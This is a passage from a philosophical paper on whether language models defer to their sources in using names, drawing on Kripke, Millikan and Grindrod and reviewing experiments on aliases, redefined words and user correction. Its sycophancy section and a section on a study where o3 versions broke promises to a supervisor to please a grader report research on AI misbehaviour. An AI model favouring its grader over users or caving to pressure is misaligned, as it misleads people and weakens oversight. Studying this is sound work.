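Kripke's sceptic attacks intentions as well as dispositions, although these arguments seem to favour intentions. If the woman once told herself always to add, the sceptic asks what she meant by "add". Similarly, a speaker who resolves to use "John Williams" for whoever her teacher uses it for could, on some perverse interpretation, have resolved to do so only until next Tuesday. Anyone who uses the sceptic's arguments against a learned disposition therefore has to explain why they don't also work against the intention to defer.

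Miller thinks that Kripke's own account of names fails. He argues that a causal chain can't exclude Kripnam, because Kripnam was also at the start of the chain. Only the speaker's disposition not to call Putnam "Kripke" excludes him, so the account becomes a dispositional theory, the kind Kripke later rejected. But this leaves out the receiver's intention to defer, which Kripke did not try to reduce to anything else. McGinn cites the same pages of *Naming and Necessity* as evidence that Kripke was content there to treat meaning as irreducible. If intentions to defer are basic facts, they may escape the sceptic's argument even though dispositions do not. In the later book, however, Kripke called this sort of answer desperate, because it leaves the nature of the basic state a mystery.

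The argument from finitude is less worrying for names than for arithmetic. David Lewis proposed that when several interpretations fit what people do, the right one assigns the most natural things to their words. Paul Boghossian doubts that naturalness applies to mathematical functions, but a man is plainly more natural than a composite of Kripke and Putnam. Lewis's proposal doesn't help with the argument from error, because the composer and the guitarist are equally natural.

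A tracking disposition does have an advantage over Smith's habit of not carrying, because the standard for the model lies outside it, in how its source texts use the name. If those texts never credit the composer with "Cavatina", a model that does so departs from them, however regularly it does it. But a departure isn't necessarily a mistake. In Millikan's chess example, someone who intends to play the same game as the others but has learned a wrong rule plays wrongly, while someone who moves the pieces without that intention isn't playing chess wrongly. By the same reasoning, a model with no purpose of following anyone would merely use "John Williams" differently from its sources.

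### Functions and malfunctions

Millikan answers Kripke's sceptic by appealing to biological purposes. The function of an organ is whatever its predecessors did that explains why organs of that kind still exist. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping kept earlier animals alive, so only the pumping is their function. A diseased heart that can no longer pump still has that function but fails to perform it. A function therefore sets a standard that an actual disposition can fail to meet.

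Millikan's main example is the male hoverfly, which intercepts females by turning in response to a moving spot on his retina. The turn equals the spot's angle from the centre minus a tenth of its angular velocity, plus or minus 180 degrees. Suppose that, because of how their nervous systems work, no males react to spots moving in one direction at between 500 and 510 degrees per second. Their dispositions then fit a "quoverfly" rule that includes an exception for those speeds. Millikan holds that they still have the function of following the original rule, because their ancestors caught females by turning and never by staying where they were.

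Millikan similarly excludes rules with exceptions that add nothing to the explanation. A coat keeps its owner warm because it has a fur lining, and adding that the coat is red explains nothing more. This approach, like Lewis's proposal, assumes that some properties really are simpler or more natural than others. She accepts this openly, since she isn't trying to explain how nature comes to have kinds.

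Functions can also be new. A rat that falls ill after eating soap will avoid the taste of soap from then on. The rat inherited the mechanism that produces such aversions, but on Millikan's account it now has the further purpose of avoiding soap, even if no rat has ever eaten soap before and an infection caused the illness. She thinks people acquire their purposes in using words in a broadly similar way, through learning mechanisms that evolution supplied.

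A language model has no such ancestry, so any function it has must come from elsewhere, most naturally from training. Goldstein and Levinstein compare training to natural selection because weight settings that reduce prediction error are more likely to survive. Suppose that part of a network makes *Star Wars* more probable in passages about the composer, and that it survived training because the source texts continue that way. Its function would then be to make the model's words match the sources' use of the name. If it sometimes leads the model to mention "Cavatina" as well, it fails to perform that function. This would be a failure even if it happened every time and nobody ever updated the weights again, because functions depend on the past.

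This also gives the right result when the sources are wrong. If most of a model's source texts confuse the two musicians, a model that repeats the confusion is working properly, although what it writes is false. Similarly, a person who defers to a badly informed friend may defer properly and still say something false.

### Grindrod on words and naming practices

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) applies Millikan's theory to the words a model produces rather than to the network. In her later work, Millikan treats words as conventions that people reproduce because they serve a purpose for both speaker and hearer. She calls this purpose a stabilizing function because it encourages speakers to keep using a word and hearers to keep responding in the same way. Declarative sentences, for example, have the function of producing beliefs in hearers. A use of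 a word gets its function from the earlier uses it reproduces, whatever is in the producer's mind, and it still has that function when it fails to perform it.

A model's words then have meaning if they belong to the same line of reproduction as ours. For Grindrod, this depends on whether a word's stabilizing function helps explain why the model produced it. The function plays no part when an ant happens to trace a word in the sand. He thinks it plays a part when a large model produces the word, since the model has analysed the factors that lead people to use it. He thinks it plays no part when a program only predicts each word from the one before.

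The last contrast is too sharp. "Holmes" often follows "Sherlock" in the simple program's counts because people found the name useful for talking about the detective. If it had served no purpose, people would have dropped it and the counts would be different. So the stabilizing function helps explain the simple program's output too, though much less of it. A large model can respond more finely to the purposes for which people use a word, and this matters most when one spelling has several uses. "John Williams", for example, has at least two lines of reproduction behind it. A model that takes account of a mention of *Star Wars* can follow one line rather than the other, which is impossible for a program that uses only the previous word.

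Grindrod also uses Gareth Evans's later account of names, on which a community keeps a body of information about each person it names. Producers add to the information because they can recognise the person and deal with him directly, whereas consumers only draw on it. Everyone alive today is a consumer of "Aristotle". Grindrod argues that models are always consumers, because they have no direct dealings with the people they write about. As evidence that models have stored the relevant information, he cites experiments in which BERT, GPT-2 and other models had some success in classifying the people, places and organisations that a text mentions, without special training for the task.

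A model's use of a name can be mistaken because it can misreport the community's information. A consumer who says that the composer recorded "Cavatina" misreports what producers know about him. It is less clear what mistake a consumer makes if she has merged the information about two people, since she could be misreporting either. Evans required speakers to intend to take part in a particular naming practice, and Grindrod drops this requirement for models. He suggests that one could settle which practice a use belongs to by borrowing Michaelson's idea that later events may help determine what a word referred to. On this view, if the user's next question is about *Star Wars*, the model was talking about the composer.

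This may work when the conversation continues, but it wrongly makes whether the model made a mistake depend on what happens later. Suppose a model is answering a question about the music of *Star Wars* and, after naming John Williams, drifts into describing the career of the guitarist with the same name. If the user then asks about guitars, it would be odd to conclude that the answer had been about the guitarist from the start. What led the model to use the name is a better guide. Here, that was the user's question and the texts about the composer that the question made relevant.

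### Which effect training selects

Anyone who appeals to function has to say which effect explains why something survived. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), by Cappelen and Dever, reports the common objection that histories of selection don't settle this. A frog's tongue catches flies, but it also catches small dark moving things, and in the frog's natural surroundings these are usually the same.

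The function that pretraining gives a model might be to lower prediction error or to match source usage. These hardly differ, because the error measures how far the model's probabilities are from the words in the texts. It is harder to decide whether the function is to match the sources' words or to use them for the same things. For male hoverflies, catching females is part of the function, because a male that turned at exactly the right angle but never reached a female left no offspring. But a model could learn to continue texts perfectly well in an artificial language that nobody has ever interpreted, as Grindrod points out. He concludes, as Patrick Butlin did in 2021 before changing his mind, that pretraining alone doesn't give a network functions that concern the world.

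This would be a serious problem for a theory of thought, but it is less serious for a theory of deference, which only needs the model to follow its sources and can let them supply the reference. Suppose a scribe who can't read Greek has the job of copying a Greek chronicle letter by letter. If he writes one king's name in place of another's, he has made a mistake by a standard that concerns only letters, and the copy now contains a false statement about a king he has never heard of. The scribe intends to copy correctly, whereas a model may intend nothing, but the case shows that we can use a standard for matching words to catch mistakes about people.

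However, such a standard also counts mere differences in wording as failures. A model that writes "film scores" where its sources would have written "film music" falls short by the same measure as one that confuses two musicians. To explain why only the second has misused a name, a defender needs functions for parts of the network as well as for the whole. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) offers a helpful comparison with evolution, which selects only for reproduction but builds organs, such as the liver, that have more specific functions. If part of a model survived training because it kept the facts about two musicians apart, and so improved predictions about both, keeping them apart would be its function. Whether models contain such parts is an empirical question.

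Post-training changes what training selects for. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that models trained on human feedback are especially likely to have states that are about the world. If raters mark answers as true or false, training can favour answers for fitting the facts, not just for resembling earlier text. Grindrod finds it odd that such a marginal stage of training could make the difference between meaning and no meaning, when pretraining accounts for most of what models can do. This isn't a strong objection, because a brief process can give a thing its function, as when a locksmith takes less than a minute to cut a key from a blank that took much longer to make.

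A better objection is that raters reward what they believe or like. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in counting behaviour as successful when it produces the kind of outcome that helped establish the disposition behind it. Suppose raters can't tell the two musicians apart and prefer the more colourful biography. A model that learns from them to credit the composer with "Cavatina" then succeeds by Shea's standard, though it fails by the standard of pretraining.

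Millikan's theory allows an item to have conflicting functions, so the model can do well by one standard and badly by another. The standard from pretraining seems to be the relevant one for deference. The raters in this example were rewarding a more interesting story about the composer, and none of them was proposing to use his name for anyone else. If developers instead deliberately trained a model to use an old name for a new product, the name would have a new function in that model's answers.

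The rat example also suggests how to treat names that a user introduces, such as "Napoleon" for her aardvark. If training selected a general mechanism for using names as the surrounding passage introduces them, the model would acquire the function of using "Napoleon" for the aardvark in that conversation, as the rat acquired the function of avoiding soap. If the model then said that the aardvark had lost at Waterloo, it would be mistaken by the user's standard.

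### Gradient descent as selection

All this assumes that training is a kind of selection. Unlike natural selection, training usually involves one model, which neither competes with others nor reproduces. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, argues that selection requires neither. He requires that a system's features vary randomly, that some states last longer than others, and that each state lasts about as long as the states just before it. He thinks training meets these conditions because the random choice of training examples makes the weights vary, weights that predict badly change more than weights that predict well, and small steps keep each state close to the last.

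Each step follows the gradient toward lower error, so the variation isn't blind. Arthur replies that breeders also bias the variation in their animals, and that including such cases does little harm. The comparison is inexact because a breeder chooses among puppies that already exist, whereas gradient descent calculates a change before anyone has tried it. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) instead locates the variation in the random starting weights, from which training strengthens the useful patterns and weakens the rest.

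For Millikan's purposes, why the weights persist matters more than how they first arose. Her rat, for instance, doesn't try out aversions at random and keep the best one. A weight in a trained model has its value partly because, over many steps, the predictions it contributed to were close enough to the texts that training left it roughly unchanged. This explains the weight by its past effects, as her theory requires.

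But Arthur's conditions are too generous to be an account of function. He also thinks that selection could explain the share of sunlight that the Earth reflects, since some values might last longer than others. Nobody would say that the Earth had made a mistake if it began to reflect less. So even if Arthur is right that training is a form of selection, it doesn't follow that what it selects can malfunction. Training differs from the Earth's case because it corrects the weights against actual texts, so it is natural to speak of failure when the trained model departs from them. But a sceptic could say that the failure belongs to the developers, who set up the comparison for their own ends.

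On Millikan's theory, functions don't always come from designers, so the sceptic's reply is unconvincing. Most developers have presumably never thought about which John Williams recorded "Cavatina", but the texts that shaped the weights distinguish the guitarist from the composer.

### When a stable error becomes a new meaning

On a purely dispositional view, an error that became regular enough would stop being an error. The appeal to function avoids this result. If a model confuses the two musicians a million times after its training has finished, the last use of the name is as mistaken as the first, because the repetitions don't affect why the model has the weights it has.

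Errors can become established once people or later models copy them. For example, a model that helps hikers plan their routes might regularly use the name "Lake Orin" for a smaller, unnamed lake next to the real Lake Orin. At first, hikers who follow its directions end up at the wrong lake. But some of them start using the name for the smaller lake, arrange to meet there, and write about it online. Developers then train a new model partly on what these hikers have written. By then, people keep using the name for the smaller lake because it helps them find one another there, so in Millikan's terms the name has a new stabilizing function. If the new model follows the hikers' usage, it is not making a mistake, even though the first model was.

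There may be no exact day on which the name changed its reference, and an intention to defer wouldn't determine one either. In the Madagascar case, everybody intended to follow earlier speakers and the reference changed anyway. Grindrod similarly accepts that models, though only consumers of names, could change a naming practice if they had enough influence.

A popular error about someone can leave the reference of his name unchanged. If thousands of people came to believe from a chatbot that the composer recorded "Cavatina", their belief would be false, but his name would still refer to him. The hikers changed the reference of a name because they began to use it when dealing with a different lake.

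### If the appeal to function fails

If training isn't selection of the right kind, or if it selects for nothing more specific than a resemblance between texts, the substitution thesis could still survive in a weaker form. A sentence can be false even if nothing that produced it had a purpose. For example, a photocopy of a false sentence is still false. If "John Williams" in a model's biography depends on texts about the composer, and the claim about "Cavatina" depends on texts about the guitarist, the biography says something false about the composer. The model hasn't introduced a new name either, because it would have spelled the name differently if its sources had. But defenders of the thesis could then say only that the model's use differed from its sources' use, not that the model had failed to follow them, as a speaker who intends to defer can.

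Without functions, the identity thesis would be in greater difficulty. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, someone who intends to see a play on Wednesday fulfils the intention by going and fails to fulfil it by staying at home. A state that nothing could fulfil or frustrate isn't an intention, so a defender of the thesis would need some other account of what a tracking disposition requires of the model. An interpretationist might say that the best explanation of the model's behaviour assigns it an aim, but Kripke's sceptic would then ask why that aim is following the sources rather than another aim that fits its behaviour so far equally well.

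The sceptic can ask the same about people. Kripke himself found it incredible that all language should be meaningless, so most philosophers assume there is some answer in the human case. If the answer is that intentions are basic, with no further explanation, a learned disposition can't be an intention, and only the substitution thesis remains. If the answer is historical, as Millikan thinks, it may extend to models, but the identity thesis would still need more than a function, since a heart has a function and can fail at it without intending to pump.

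## Behavioural tests of whether models follow source usage

Much of the argument so far depends on what trained models do when they encounter a new name, a redefined word or a correction. Researchers have run experiments on all three, but mostly to prevent errors or flattery rather than to study reference. Many of the experiments also tested facts instead of words, so applying their results to deference requires care.

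### What the views predict

The substitution thesis predicts that a model will use a name as the relevant source uses it, and would have used the name differently if that source had. The thesis doesn't require a model to prefer good sources or to accept corrections. The identity thesis predicts more, because people who intend to follow others' usage care which speakers are good guides to it. They change their usage as soon as they learn that it came from a misprint, and they don't abandon an established use just because one person says it's wrong. Horwich's account of deference makes much the same predictions about correction.

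Experiments can't settle whether deferring requires an intention to defer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, take Kripke's point to be that a speaker defers only if she intends to, so a model without intentions could pass every test and still not defer. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Butlin holds that models defer simply by adjusting their use of words to patterns of human usage. On that view, every trained model already defers. Experiments can still show how far a learned disposition produces the behaviour expected of a speaker who intends to defer, and whether models do more than imitate the most common pattern or agree with the user.

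### Aliases from reliable and unreliable sources

The experiment that comes closest to deference is a fairly early one. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) took facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced most of their names with random strings. They then trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on definitions of these aliases and on questions and answers about the people. Each definition began with one of two other random strings, which stood for a reliable and an unreliable source. Definitions from the reliable source fitted the answers, so if one linked "xyz" with Cleopatra, the answers described xyz as a queen. An unreliable definition might link "abc" with Socrates even though the answers about abc were false of him.

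The second round of training used only definitions of new aliases, some from each source. The model then answered questions about the new aliases more accurately if the definition had come from the reliable source. The difference was small but held across 20 runs, each with new aliases and source strings. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because the first round changed how the model learned in the second without being designed to.

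This resembles deferring to a better source in several ways. The reliable source was reliable about whom a name stands for, which is what a borrower needs to know. The source strings meant nothing beforehand, so the preference must have come from the sources' records. The second round did not reward the preference, since it contained no questions that a good definition could help to answer. A source's record could also outweigh direct evidence of use. When the records were 95% consistent, the model relied more on who had defined an alias than on how the training answers used it, much as someone might trust a dictionary over conversations she has heard. The model ignored the source when the records were no better than chance.

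*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) suggests that the model infers how reliable each source is. Krasheninnikov and colleagues, who are more cautious, found that training steps on reliable definitions tended to change the weights in the same direction as steps on the matching questions, and that this tendency was weaker for unreliable definitions. If this explains the effect, the model absorbs some definitions better than others without judging their sources. That would be enough for the substitution thesis, which requires only the result, but it would be weak evidence that the model intends to defer.

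Other details also suggest that the model's disposition is less flexible than a person's trust. The effect appeared only when the famous name came last in the definition, although a person would learn the same thing from either order. When asked directly for the name of the person behind an alias, the model did best on definitions from a third source that was new to it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues couldn't explain this, though the model did best with the reliable source when they combined the two rounds of training. They also used toy data, and the effect became noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters.

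In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found little sign that credibility matters in a much larger model. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents that supported a false claim, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, and varied who appeared in the documents. Well-known experts, fictional experts and no identifiable people produced about the same level of belief. Belief increased much more when the documents agreed with one another and stated the claim directly. These results are compatible with Krasheninnikov's because the sources in that study had established records earlier in the same training, whereas the experts in these documents had not. A good reputation may also add little when 40,000 documents already agree.

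Consistency also mattered in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026), which trained models from scratch on texts that solved the same mathematics problems both correctly and incorrectly. A model that only matched frequencies would have given the correct solutions half of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave them 59%. But in larger models, a learnable false rule moved the correct share from 5 points above the frequency-matching level to 7 points below it. If names work the same way, scattered misuses will partly cancel out in training, but a model will readily learn a misuse that a group of writers shares. The case of Marco Polo's readers shows that an intention to defer doesn't protect people from shared misuses either.

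### New words

Words that appear after a model's training data ends provide a natural test of covariation. In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) collected 4,271 new Korean words, dated their first appearance, and tested 21 models on them. On average, the proprietary models correctly defined 34.7% of the words from before their training data ended and 11.1% of later ones, some of which they could presumably work out from the words' parts. But a word's use during the training period did not guarantee that a model could define it. Five models that Kim and colleagues studied more closely defined only 13% to 30% of the words from the last year their training covered.

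A single sentence containing the word raised the proprietary models' scores by about 20 points, for both older and newer words. Models were also good at picking the right new word to fill a gap in a sentence, and did so 85.9% of the time even for words they couldn't define. The rest of the sentence helps them choose, but the result still resembles the case of people who can use "Feynman" in conversation but can say almost nothing about him.

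Training can also teach models the general skill of learning a word from a few uses. In *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had models practise on many words, each time reading a few sentences that used a word and then producing another sentence that used it. With this practice, models trained only on about as much child-directed language as a person hears did about as well as a large model trained on vastly more text. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), the experimenters froze a model's existing weights, added a new word, and adjusted only the numbers that represent that word until the model responded to it as their examples required. The model couldn't produce the word itself, but everything distinctive about its response came from the contexts in which the experimenters had used the word.

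The substitution thesis relies on such a skill to explain how a model can follow a user who names her aardvark Napoleon. These experiments don't test whether the model can keep a new use of a word separate from an old one, because all the words were new to it.

### Redefining a familiar word

Evidence from the early 2020s suggested that larger models might be worse at following a new use of an old word. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports on the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. One winning task, "redefine", gave a familiar symbol or word a new meaning. One example redefined π as 462 and asked for its first digit. The correct answer was 4, but larger models were more likely to answer 3. In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023), a short program swapped the names of two Python functions, "len" and "print". When continuing the program, models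 were more likely to ignore the swap than to follow it, and larger models again did worse.

The trend didn't last. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) had already found that still larger models recovered on six of the contest's eleven tasks, and that one worked example in the prompt stopped the decline on all eleven. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) repeated the redefinition task with 1,244 human-written items. GPT-6-astra followed the new meaning on 99.8% of them and GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0%, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so on only 63.0%. The best current models can therefore follow a stated redefinition almost every time.

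Without the redefinition, both GPT models used the ordinary meaning on about 98% of items. Wu and Xiao tested this in separate prompts, so the result confirms that a redefinition does not affect the next conversation, as expected with fixed weights. A harder test would have the user drop the redefinition halfway through a conversation.

Wu and Xiao were mainly interested in what happens when the definition is missing. A distribution agreement may define "Trademarks" as only the names listed in an exhibit. When GPT-5.6-terra was given a clause requiring the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks, but not the definition, it wrongly included a similar name that wasn't on the list. It answered correctly when given the definition. Wu and Xiao also invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, and compared three kinds of word in questions that left the definitions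 out.

| Kind of word | Errors by DeepSeek V4 Flash | Errors by GPT-6-astra |
|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Invented word | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Common word with its usual meaning | 14.8% | 4.2% |

The models had more trouble with familiar words given new meanings than with words they had never seen, because they fell back on the usage they had learned in training. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 69.9% of all the questions correctly without a definition, 96.6% with the source's definition, and 70.8% when it wrote its own definition from general knowledge. The improvement therefore came from the content of the source's definition, not from prompting the model to think about the word.

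The models also gave little sign of noticing that a definition was missing. When Wu and Xiao sampled ten more answers to each question that DeepSeek V4 Flash had got wrong, all ten repeated the mistake in 41% of cases. For redefined common words, the model's stated confidence did not predict its errors. Someone who intended to use "Trademarks" as the contract does might have seen the capital letter and asked for the definitions. But the models had to choose one of four answers and couldn't ask for them, and a person who saw only that clause might easily have made the same mistake.

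An old meaning can still affect a model that follows the new one. In *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, Wang (2026) redefined "doctor" as "forest", asked for a related word, and compared the probabilities of "forest" and "hospital". A control prompt replaced "doctor" with a bland word such as "class". In all 11 model settings, the new meaning had a smaller advantage when the redefined word was familiar. On average, familiarity cut the odds in favour of the new meaning by a factor of about 4 to 15, depending on the model. Stronger ordinary associations produced more interference, except in pairs of opposites, such as "small" redefined as "big".

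This isn't evidence that the models were failing to follow the definition. In Wang's example, "forest" was still about 3,000 times as probable as "hospital". Wang based the design on the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a printed colour word. They find this harder when the word "red" is printed in blue, even though they intend to name the ink colour.

A model can abruptly return to ordinary usage within a single prompt. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 870 pairs of words. For example, they told the model to interpret "letter" as "mouse" and asked it to finish a sentence about a cat chasing something small and grey. Averaged over all the pairs, the redefinition raised the probability of the substitute word (such as "letter") from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the usual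 word (such as "mouse") from 18% to 2%. But if an ordinary sentence such as "The mouse eats crumbs" came between the instruction and the sentence to be finished, the model again preferred the usual word.

Telling someone to interpret "letter" as "mouse" doesn't strictly forbid them to call a mouse a mouse, and a listener who heard the speaker go on using "mouse" for the animal might reasonably do the same. So the model's behaviour may not be unreliable, even though nobody had withdrawn the redefinition. The model seems to have combined what the speaker said about a word with how the speaker used it, as people who defer to one another also have to do. We still lack a test of whether it would respond with a clarifying question when the two conflicted.

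### When sources disagree

A prompt may also contradict what a model learned in training. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), models are more likely to keep to a memorised answer when its subject is common in their training texts. This is sensible, since a contradicting claim about a well-known city needs more support than one about a village. But rewording the question or adding unrelated prose to the prompt could also change how often models keep to the memorised answer, even though neither gives any reason to trust one source over another.

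Developers can strengthen a model's tendency to follow the prompt. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used reinforcement learning to make models treat whatever appeared inside a special tag as true. When tested on 50 facts from two public datasets not used in training, the models accepted between 74% and 100% of the facts without mentioning that they came from the prompt. The models learned a strong disposition to follow a source, but this disposition does not distinguish good sources from bad ones.

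To some extent, models do distinguish between more and less credible sources in a prompt. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting statements about fictional people, places and organisations, so that the models couldn't rely on memory. The models generally preferred government sources to newspapers, and preferred both to private individuals and social media users. But repeating the less credible source's statement could reverse the preference. A reader who defers to a newspaper's correction keeps to it however often the mistake is repeated, because she knows that repetition doesn't make the mistake more credible.

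Instructions to ignore a source don't fully work either. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), models summarised two texts after being told to disregard the unreliable one. When the unreliable text came from Reddit and the other from an encyclopedia or newspaper, the Reddit text still influenced 57% to 87% of the summaries by GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3. Current models are well ahead of these and may do better.

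### Correction by users

Studies of sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users too readily, test whether models accept true corrections and resist false ones. These corrections are almost all about facts, so the studies show how models treat correction in general rather than correction about a word.

Older tests often failed to separate the two kinds of change. *FIGS* (2026) criticises SycEval, which challenged a model's answers and counted any change between right and wrong as sycophancy. A model that corrected a mistake after a valid objection therefore scored as badly as one that caved in. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured the two separately in four open models. If a model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. If the first answer was wrong, the model received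 a note with evidence for the right answer, presented either as a reference or as the user's own opinion.

| Model | Gave up a right answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer from a reference note | Corrected it when the user gave the note as an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
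| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

The two Llama models look obedient, but the last column suggests that obedience doesn't fully explain their behaviour. A model that simply did what users wanted should have accepted the note at least as often when it came from the user, but all four models accepted it less often. Qwen3-8B also resisted most of the pressure and still accepted more than half of the good corrections. Horwich's deferential speaker should behave roughly this way, but should accept more of the good corrections.

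When Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to stick to its answers on a set of fact-checking questions, it gave up right answers 33 percentage points less often, but it also corrected wrong ones about 50 points less often.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found a similar connection in four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Claude Opus 5 adopted an answer that the user suggested 21% of the time, and one from a source described as trustworthy 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Opus 5, which adopted the user's answers less often, also made less use of good sources, even when they would have corrected a mistake.

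Shapira and colleagues also had users and other sources support different wrong answers. When the models changed their answers, they more often switched to the one backed by the source that looked more trustworthy. They also followed a source more often the more it had supposedly been right before. In another condition, the models were told that only a private grader, not the user, would see the answer. This made little difference to how far the user's claim swayed them. The models seem to have been swayed more because they gave the claim too much weight as evidence than because they were trying to please anyone.

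However, the models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. If the same holds for words, a confident user could lead a model to misuse one, but a model given both the user's claim and a dictionary would probably follow the dictionary in most cases.

### The grader as a rival target

Reinforcement learning can also lead a model to follow the grader that scores its answers. When the grader rewards what users and developers want, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which of them it is following. To distinguish them, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other set reversed these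 preferences. Any difference in the copies' behaviour showed whose preferences they followed.

One test made versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training choose between finishing a task and keeping a promise to a supervisor. An earlier version broke the promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded task completion, and 24% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

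Some of their other tests, which are closer to word use, involved conventions in computer code, such as whether to write text in double quotes. As with the choice between two names, either option works, and the choice depends on whom one is following. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions increasingly sided with the grader against users and developers, while their preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little.

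These were unreleased versions without the usual safety training, and none of the tests concerned what a word refers to. But the results show that a model's good usage might depend on its having learned that graders reward it. Such a model would call an orator "Cicero", as everyone else does, until it came to believe that a grader preferred "Catiline". Similarly, a pupil who uses names correctly only to pass an exam still refers to Cicero when she uses his name. The result therefore threatens the claim that the model's disposition is an intention to follow other speakers, but not the substitution thesis in ordinary cases.

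### A worked test

None of these experiments combines a familiar name, a better source and a change of usage, but a single design could. Suppose a map shows three islands, numbered 14, 15 and 16. In texts that use only the numbers, island 14 has a red lighthouse, island 15 a white one and island 16 a green one. One publication, the Bureau, uses the invented name "Tarnivek" for island 14 in 100 passages. Another, the Newsletter, uses it for island 15 in 900.

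Before training on this name, the model trains on several hundred other invented place names, as in Krasheninnikov's first round. Ordinary letters and timetables always use those names as the Bureau does, never as the Newsletter does. The publications' names should be random strings, since Schuster and colleagues found that models already favour official sources. A second model gets the same training with the two publications' roles swapped, so that the Newsletter is the reliable one.

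The experimenters then ask what colour the lighthouse on Tarnivek is. To answer, the model has to connect the name with an island and the island with its lighthouse, rather than repeat a sentence it has seen. This separates the design from experiments like the one in *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), which trained a model on biographies of the same person that contradicted each other about one detail, such as where the person studied. The Bureau and the Newsletter instead disagree about which island has the name.

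The change of usage comes last. The user shows the model a Bureau notice that moves the name Tarnivek to island 16 from the start of 2040, and asks about two letters that mention Tarnivek, one from 2035 and one from 2041. The dates matter because models often give an outdated fact even when they have learned its replacement. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026), putting a date before the question recovered the newer fact in 61% to 81% of such cases.

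The table shows the answer each kind of model should favour. "Tracking" here means following the source with the better record, and "imitation" means following the most common use in the training texts.

| Question | Tracking | Mere imitation | Obedience to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse on Tarnivek, no further context | Red | White | No prediction |
| The same, asked of the second model | White | White | No prediction |
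| The same, asked of the first model after the user insists, without a source, that Tarnivek is island 16 | Red | White | Green |
| Lighthouse in the 2041 letter, after the Bureau's notice | Green | White | Green |
| Lighthouse in the 2035 letter, after the same notice | Red | White | Green |

A model that copied the latest mention of the name would give the same answers as an obedient one in the last three rows. To tell the two apart, the experimenters could attribute the unsupported claim to a passer-by, as Shapira and colleagues did with their neutral third party. An obedient model should then stop answering "green" in the third row, while a copying model should keep giving that answer. The experimenters should also ask about a reader's letter in the Newsletter that describes a camping trip on Tarnivek. The right answer is "white", even for the first model, because the reader was following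 the Newsletter. A model that answered "red" would be wrongly applying the better source's usage to the letter.

A run of white answers from the first model wouldn't refute the substitution thesis, because the model could have borrowed the name from the Newsletter, just as someone with badly informed friends borrows their usage. It would count against the thesis if a model's answer changed with irrelevant wording, or if a model said Tarnivek was island 14 and then said its lighthouse was white, since its use of the name would then follow neither source. The identity thesis requires the pattern in the tracking column, especially the different answers for the two letters. To give those answers, a model has to combine a single notice with what it already knows about who sets the usage and when each letter was written.

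## Evidence from inside models

A model could give all the right answers about Tarnivek in two ways. It might have an internal state that represents how the Bureau uses names and that affects its answers whenever one of those names comes up. Or it might have many unconnected habits, one for each name, that happen to produce the same answers. Experimenters can make the second explanation less likely by trying new names, but they can test only a limited number.

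Whether a model has one general state or a bundle of habits matters little to the substitution thesis. A bundle of habits can replace a deferential intention for every name it covers if it makes each use of the name depend on the right source. The distinction matters more to the identity thesis. A woman who means to follow her friends' usage has one general practice that explains how she uses many names, including names she has not yet heard. A state with the same role in a model would have to guide the use of many names and represent how other speakers use a name, rather than how common the name is or what is true of its bearer. Altering the state would have to change whom the model writes about. When the model received evidence that it had misused a name, the correction would have to work through this state.

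Finding such a state would strongly support the identity thesis. Failing to find one would be weaker evidence against it, since we agree that Martha is talking about Obama without scanning her brain.

### What researchers can measure

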